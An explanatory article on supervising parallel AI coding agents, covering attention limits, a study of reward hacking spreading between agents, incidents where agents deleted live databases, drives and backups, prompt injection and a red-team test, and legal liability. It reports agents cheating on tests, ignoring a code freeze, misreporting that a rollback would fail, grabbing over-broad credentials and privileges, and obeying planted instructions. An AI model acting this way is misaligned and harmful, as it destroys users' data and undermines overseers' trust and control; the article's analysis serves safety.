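Two other commands affect how much attention an agent needs. With `/grill-me`, the agent asks its questions before it starts, so it is less likely to interrupt her later. With `/goal`, it approves its own plan, asks for no clarification and returns when it judges the task complete. She is free for longer, but she gives up the plan review, when a misunderstanding takes the least work to correct.

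### How many agents can one person keep busy?

Researchers who study how people control robots have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the *fan-out*. It depends on the *neglect time*, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and the time a person spends on it before she can leave it alone again:

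fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose an agent works usefully for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention. The fan-out is (20 + 5) / 5, or five agents. The user spends five minutes on the first, then five on each of the other four, and gets back to the first just as it needs her again. If each agent needs ten minutes of attention, the fan-out drops to (20 + 10) / 10, or three.

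The last column of the table shows how many 20-minute stretches of agent work she could set going in an hour if she did nothing else:

| Attention per stretch | Agents she can keep busy | Stretches per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 11 | 30 |
| 5 minutes | 5 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 6 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 3 |

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with people who steered simulated robots through mazes in search of targets. People kept an average of 1.5 robots moving at once when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a way round nearby obstacles. In mazes with fewer obstacles, this rose to 9.1. The number therefore depended on the difficulty of the task as well as the robots' ability. Similarly, an agent that needs little help with a small website may need a lot with an old payment system.

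When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times as fast, the number that people kept moving fell from 4.4 to 1.6, because each robot got stuck sooner. The same should happen with software agents. If each agent works for 20 minutes at a stretch and then needs five minutes of attention, the user can keep five busy. If the agents do the same work in ten minutes and still need five minutes of attention, she can keep only three busy, but she still gets through 12 stretches an hour. The attention each stretch needs limits her output, so the number of agents she has running is a poor measure of how much she gets done.

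Giving several agents the same instructions can reduce that attention. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier findings that an operator can command eight to twelve robots, and notes that a single command to many robots spreads the interaction time across all of them. A programmer could likewise write one brief for updating 12 similar web pages and assign three pages to each of four agents, though she would still have to check all 12.

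### Why is the real number lower?

In the simple formula, every intervention takes the same amount of time, however many agents are running. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: deciding which robot needs attention, recalling its goals and problems, working out what it should do, and giving the command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows.

Suppose the user with five agents needs three minutes to remember what an agent was doing before she spends five minutes helping it. Her interaction time rises to eight minutes, which reduces the fan-out from five to 3.5 and her stretches per hour from 12 to 7.5. An inbox like Antigravity's helps her find sooner which agent needs attention, but she still has to remember what she asked it to do and why.

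Programmers run into both problems. *ParallelPilot* (2026) reports on 14 developers who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. The developers missed agents that had stalled or needed input, and lost track of which session was working on which feature. If an agent stops with a question after two minutes and nobody notices for another 18, it has worked for only a tenth of the time.

This kind of waiting can greatly reduce the number. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) added waiting times to a simulation of one person controlling several drones. The predicted number of drones fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because the operator lost track of the situation and didn't realise that a drone needed attention. Even in a highly automated system, where she had to handle only exceptions, it fell by 36 per cent.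 If the same reductions applied to the five agents, she could keep about three busy with the 36 per cent reduction and fewer than two with the 67 per cent reduction.

People also misjudge how long they can leave a machine alone. Olsen and Wood found that users often redirected robots early because they didn't trust them or could see trouble ahead. According to *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), the robot's ability sets only an upper limit for the team, which falls further below that limit the more a person misjudges the robot's ability. The two most common versions of the formula gave numbers that were too high. A user who misjudges an agent may waste time checking a reliable one every five minutes, or have to throw away most of an hour's work after leaving an unreliable one alone.

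**The final review** usually takes longer than the interventions before it. Suppose a job has four 20-minute stretches of agent work. The user spends five minutes on the brief, five on each of three interventions, and 30 reviewing the result. That makes 80 minutes of agent work and 50 minutes of attention, so the fan-out is 130/50, or 2.6. If she counts only the interventions, she'll start five jobs and end up with a queue of finished work she hasn't read.

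A person running several agents can save time by reviewing some work less closely. In *Agent Factory Recap* (Lador, 2026), the Google engineer Rody Davis says he judges a marketing site mainly by how it looks, but cares a lot about the data formats and interfaces of the software behind a service. He makes that choice deliberately, based on what could go wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can also start approving work by reflex, as they do with permission prompts, and that this can go on for a long time before anything fails.

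**Tasks that depend on each other** can't all run at once. If one agent has to design a database before others can build the order form and sales report that use it, starting all three together makes two of them guess at the design. Olsen and Wood saw something similar when all their robots started in one corner of the maze, which was too crowded for most of them to be useful, however many the person could have controlled.

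Even tasks that look independent may need somebody to compare the results. The consultant could divide her 40 receipts among four agents, ten each. If one agent got a photo of a hotel bill and another got the PDF of the same bill, each would enter it correctly, but the combined sheet would charge Harlow twice. Three agents produce three pairs of results that might conflict, and five produce ten. A single agent with all 40 receipts would be more likely to spot the duplicate, and it would need only minutes to do the job.

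### How many agents do people run at once?

Most Codex users run one agent at a time. In the week before 11 June 2026, 67.4 per cent of users on business plans and 63.9 per cent of those on personal plans never had two agents working at the same time. Most of the rest never had more than two. At OpenAI, 10.7 per cent of users ran only one agent at a time, and 28.6 per cent ran five or more at once.

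Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous if they worked in different threads and overlapped for more than 30 seconds, and recorded each person's highest number for the week. Somebody who had five agents running for one minute on Tuesday therefore counts the same as somebody who ran five all week. Even with a threshold this low, two-thirds of outside users had no overlap that met it.

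Total running time is a better measure of how heavily people use parallel agents. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the daily total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running around the clock. That total had risen by nearly 88 per cent since 7 April. These figures include pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as when an agent waits for a slow program to finish.

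If those agents had needed five minutes of attention for every 20 minutes of work, 71 hours of work would have taken almost 18 hours of a person's day. The heaviest users must therefore give their agents much less attention than that. Perhaps their tasks are easy to check, or they have automated the checks, or they don't look at many of the results. Running time doesn't show which of these is true, or how much of the work they used.

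### Can one agent check another?

A user can save attention by handing some of the review to another agent. If this cut her share from ten minutes per stretch to five, she could keep five agents busy instead of three. Whether this is safe depends partly on how agents affect one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. *Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

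Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and required the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or it could cheat, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

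Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, labelled to show whether the system had accepted it. Ninety-four per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Even with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one extra sentence, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

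#### The reviewer caught the cheats, but they still spread

In one experiment, an AI reviewer decided whether to accept each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats, although it was the same model as the agents doing the work. An agent can therefore recognise a kind of cheating that it might commit itself. But the count leaves out honest submissions, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have caught all 172 cheats. The cheats also broke an explicit rule, and a reviewer would probably find it harder to notice that an agent had misunderstood what the user wanted.

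Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", and 59 of these 172 agents still cheated. Vaid suggests two reasons why cheating spreads. An "accepted" label works as permission, which explains why agents copied the same cheat much more often with that label than without it. The record also shows agents a method that passes the test, whatever the label is.

A checking agent can keep bad work out of the finished product and still leave it where other agents will learn from it. Separate working copies wouldn't have prevented this, since every agent in the experiments already had a private copy of its task. The cheats spread through the shared record, and a code repository or a common file of notes could spread them the same way.

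Warnings helped if they came early. In teams where one member had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning. That fell to 12 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and to two after a second warning. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning. Adding a line to the record about an audit that had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

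Starting a new agent also seemed to reduce cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 per cent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if its record had been empty.

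#### How far do the results apply?

The rates come from experiments designed to encourage cheating. Every problem had a test that no legitimate solution could pass, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Real projects also contain faulty tests, but most of their tests can be passed, so the share of agents that cheat in an ordinary team is likely to be lower than 94 per cent.

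The model also matters a great deal. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A user therefore can't choose a safe checker by brand.

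Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it has passed tests hidden from the agents, so that they can't write code to satisfy them. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested that yet. The consultant could use her card statement as a hidden test by keeping it from the agents and comparing it with the finished sheet herself. The agents then couldn't alter a row to match the statement, but they also couldn't use it to find the £120 parking charge, so she would have to catch that error herself.

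## What goes wrong when an agent acts with the user's access, and who answers for it?

Even an agent that never cheats can do serious harm, because it works with the user's files, passwords and accounts. It may misread the request, as when the consultant's agent put all 40 receipts on one client's bill. It may understand the request but carry it out in a harmful way, for example by deleting her original photos after converting them. Or it may follow instructions that somebody else planted in a web page, email or file.

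A clear brief prevents many misreadings, but it is less effective against a bad command halfway through a long job and does very little to stop an attacker. Most losses that reach the news come from an agent pursuing a reasonable goal in a harmful way, partly because people notice a missing database at once. A misread request may end in a slightly inflated invoice that goes unreported.

### Three losses, from request to recovery

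#### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out an agent from Replit, a platform for building apps by describing them. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to the live system. But the agent still had access to the live database and ran commands that erased the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

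The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, wouldn't work. The rollback did work, according to Lemkin's posts in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. He told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's answer.

NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. The company also began automatically separating development databases from live ones. This is a stronger safeguard than a freeze that only works if the agent follows it, because an agent without a connection to the live database can't delete it.

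#### Antigravity, late 2025

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) reports that Tassos M., a photographer and graphic designer in Greece who knew only a little about programming, asked Antigravity to build an app that would sort photos into folders by rating. He used Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. While clearing the project's temporary files, the agent erased his entire D: drive. By its own account, it had run the delete command on the top level of the drive instead of on the project folder.

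The command bypassed the Recycle Bin, and Tassos couldn't recover the files, but he had copies of most of them on another drive. Google said it was investigating. Tassos partly blamed himself for trusting the tool and partly blamed its creator for letting it run an obviously dangerous command.

#### PocketOS, April 2026

The data loss at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, is the best documented of 2026 because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the system when it encountered a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

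To do that it needed an access token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, without realising that the token could also delete stored data. The agent sent one request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

The backups in the same volume seemed to be lost too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

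Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletions made on Railway's website took effect only after 48 hours and the customer could undo them, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since added the delay to program requests too. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power, while Abdelwahab writes that tokens with narrower permissions existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

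In all three cases the agent wrote an apologetic message afterwards. Crane calls his agent's message a confession, because it listed the safety rules the agent had broken. This suggests that the model had been given the rules and broke them anyway. Such a message is poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did, and a log of the commands is more reliable. The model writes its explanation after the event, and the explanation may be as wrong as the Replit agent's answer about the rollback.

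### Three actions that auto mode stopped

Anthropic describes three near misses from its own use of Claude Code, all of which the auto mode classifier blocked:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are small groups of running programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
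- Asked to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

The users wanted the report shared and the billing access set up, so a better brief might not have helped in those two cases. After each block, Claude found a safer way or checked with the user. Anthropic picked the examples, so they show what the classifier can catch but not how often it does so.

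### How does prompt injection work?

Planted instructions can work because the user's request and the material the agent reads reach the model as text in the same context window. Developers train models to treat the request as an instruction and the rest as information, but a model can still confuse the two.

Suppose the consultant asks her agent to look for missing receipts in her email. One message, apparently from a supplier, includes instructions for AI agents to forward her recent correspondence with clients. She would find that odd and ignore it, but the agent might treat it as part of its task.

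To steal information this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. Programmers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. An agent that can't open the client correspondence can't leak it. If the agent reads only files the consultant wrote herself, the attacker can't get instructions to it, and if it can't send anything out, the data stays where it is.

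An email connector with permission to send supplies all three by itself. Data can also leave in ways that are easy to overlook, since even opening a web page sends some text to whoever runs the site. Planted instructions can also do harm without stealing anything, such as by getting the agent to delete files. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage.

#### The Trajectory Labs test

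Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist such attacks, and published the results in August 2026. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that it kept hidden from Anthropic and ran each ten times. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft, financial fraud or password phishing.

| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
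|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, permissions bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 of 720 attempted attacks succeeded with Auto-review, compared with 137 of 720 with full access, a reduction of about 70 per cent.

The test provides less evidence about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attempt without it. If the 0.09 per cent is an average over the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the drop from two to none could be chance.

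A score of zero also doesn't rule out a successful attack. The test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, but repeating a scenario isn't the same as trying a different attack, so the effective sample is closer to 72 than to 720. If those 72 were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would still be compatible with up to about 4 per cent of attacks working. Real attackers don't choose at random. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a criminal can keep adjusting an attack until it works on the model and settings the victims use.

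The comparison between the two companies has weaknesses. Trajectory Labs built the browser connection that both agents used, and it lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying models rather than complete products. Attacks on OpenAI's models succeeded more often in browser tasks, where the missing safeguards might have helped. The test also used the versions available on 17 July. OpenAI had released a new Auto-review by the time Anthropic published, and both companies have released newer models since.

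Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found a working attack on auto mode.

### What limits the damage?

Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their internet access, monitoring them, and keeping home folders and credentials out of their reach. Willison agrees. These limits apply whether an agent has made a mistake or somebody has hijacked it, because they don't rely on the model's judgement. Most users can also take simpler precautions:

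| Precaution | What it limits | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow folder | Which files the agent can read, change or delete | Links that lead out of the folder; connected services |
| A separate account | Access to private messages, files and saved logins | Whatever the user shares with that account |
| Limited credentials | What the agent can do on a service | Mistakes in the actions it may take |
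| Backups kept elsewhere | Permanent loss of data | Leaks, sent emails, and work done since the last backup |
| An undo period | Deletions that somebody notices in time | Leaks, and deletions that nobody notices |
| A spending cap | The total bill | Bad purchases below the cap |

Restricting the agent to **a narrow folder** would have saved most of Tassos's drive, if the harness enforced the limit. But a folder may contain links to files outside it. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (September 2026) reported that a developer had told Claude Code to work on copies of his files and leave the originals alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows folders that linked to the originals. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes. It also deleted the stored history he would have needed to restore them. The report relies on a Reddit post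 that has since disappeared, so the details are hard to confirm.

With **a separate account**, the agent sees only what the user shares with it. The consultant could open a second mailbox, forward her emailed receipts to it, and connect the agent only to that mailbox. A planted instruction could still reach the agent, but the agent couldn't read her correspondence with clients.

**Limited credentials** would have helped PocketOS, since a token that could only manage web addresses couldn't have deleted the database. However, the agent searched for a token itself instead of using one Crane had given it for the job, so a narrow token protects the user only if there isn't a broader one in another file.

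**Backups** failed at first in several of these cases. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series weeks before broadcast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The backup system had failed, so the editors had to recut the season from the raw footage.

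A backup is also of little use if the command that deletes the data deletes the backup too. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes such a loss with Claude Code in February 2026. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud and, to save perhaps $5–10 a month, put it in the same setup as a platform for online courses, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. He was using Terraform, which creates and removes cloud resources and keeps a record of them, but he had left that record on his old computer. Without it, the agent created duplicates of resources that already existed.

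He asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then gave it the old record for comparison. The agent loaded the record and used Terraform to destroy everything listed in it, including the live course platform and two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy he couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later, after he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his bill.

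He calls the incident his own fault. He had assumed that he could restore his backups but had never fully tested this. He now keeps some backups where Terraform can't remove them, has an automated system restore a copy every night to check that it works, and runs every destructive command himself.

**An undo period** helps only if somebody notices the deletion before the period ends. Railway's 48-hour delay would have spared Crane's customers the disruption on Saturday, since he contacted the company within ten minutes. It wouldn't help if data were deleted at 5 p.m. on Friday and nobody noticed until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours later.

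**A spending cap** can cover purchases as well as the cost of running the agent. It has to be a hard limit, because an email alert at £200 won't stop an agent that works overnight. It also has to cover all the user's agents together, because five agents with a £200 card each can spend £1,000.

### Who answers for the loss?

An AI agent has no money and isn't a legal person, so any liability falls on a person or a company. Which one depends on who suffered the loss and what the parties had agreed.

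#### The user and the AI company

Who bears the loss usually depends first on the contract. Like most software terms, the 2025 consumer terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic offered the service "as is", made users responsible for how they used it, and capped the company's liability at a small sum, such as $100 or the user's recent fees. Business contracts may be more generous, and in some countries courts can set aside unfair terms. But a subscriber who loses a week's work to a bad command should expect to recover little, even if the company was partly to blame. Replit's offer to refund Lemkin was voluntary.

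#### Employers and their customers

If the consultant's agent charges Harlow £120 for £12 of parking, Harlow will ask her for the money, and blaming the software won't help her. Similarly, employers in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain are generally liable for harm that their employees negligently cause in the course of their work, whatever tools they use.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but this one fits the ordinary rule that a business is responsible for what it tells its customers.

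An agent can also commit its user to a purchase. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if no person has reviewed the transaction. The outcome is less clear when an agent buys something its user told it not to, especially if the seller had no way of knowing.

When someone in an organisation blames the agent, people tend to ask who gave it access. After the Swedish series disappeared, the broadcaster TV4 investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not AI.

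#### Does the user's permission bind a website?

A user can let an agent into her Amazon account, but Amazon may object. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser, which can shop for its user. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an alert from the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

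Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but on 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted it. The reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. The federal act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation.
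2. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon's computers.
3. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's browser and send back instructions, but only the browser communicates with Amazon.
4. The person who accesses Amazon is therefore the user, not Perplexity.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

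Even so, a website doesn't have to admit a user's agent. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman quotes a footnote in which the court says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Goldman asks where that leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might bring claims against them instead. He sees a hard choice between respecting a site's clear wishes and protecting people from legal risk when they visit a site without studying its terms.

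Contract claims can be costly. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ won an important ruling against LinkedIn under the same anti-hacking law, but later lost on breach of contract. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

The August ruling is also narrow. It concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims, and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. The result depended on the user's own browser contacting Amazon, so a court might rule differently on an agent that browses from its developer's servers, as ChatGPT Work can.

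The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but Amazon has kept fighting. Eleven days later, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported an amended complaint in which Amazon says that Perplexity told the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. If the dispute is about which computers contacted Amazon, it could undermine the fact the ruling depended on. Amazon had meanwhile blocked Muse, Meta's AI product, from its store.

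#### When is the developer at fault?

Most published views on this question are arguments rather than law. Crane argues that written safety rules are only advice to a model, and that companies must enforce limits in the systems an agent can reach. He wants destructive requests to require a confirmation that an agent can't supply, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. He also argues that Cursor had warning, because in December 2025 one of its staff acknowledged a critical bug in its planning mode after an agent kept running commands despite being told to stop.

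Such facts could matter in a negligence case, where a court asks whether a company took reasonable care against harm it could foresee. Each published loss makes the next one easier to foresee. Google advertised Antigravity to hobbyists as well as professionals, which also makes harm easier to foresee because a hobbyist is less likely to recognise a dangerous command. A developer could answer that Tassos chose a mode without approvals and that PocketOS had no recent backup elsewhere.

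Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* describes Railway's post as admitting some culpability. That is a weak legal argument, because US federal courts generally don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. A court would also have to divide the blame for the PocketOS deletion among Crane's company, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic, and there is little precedent for how to do so.

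Product liability differs from negligence because the injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that a defective product caused the damage. US courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. A new European Union directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Consumers will be able to claim for destroyed data, but not for data they use professionally. A family's lost photos could qualify, but the consultant's receipts and Crane's booking records would not.
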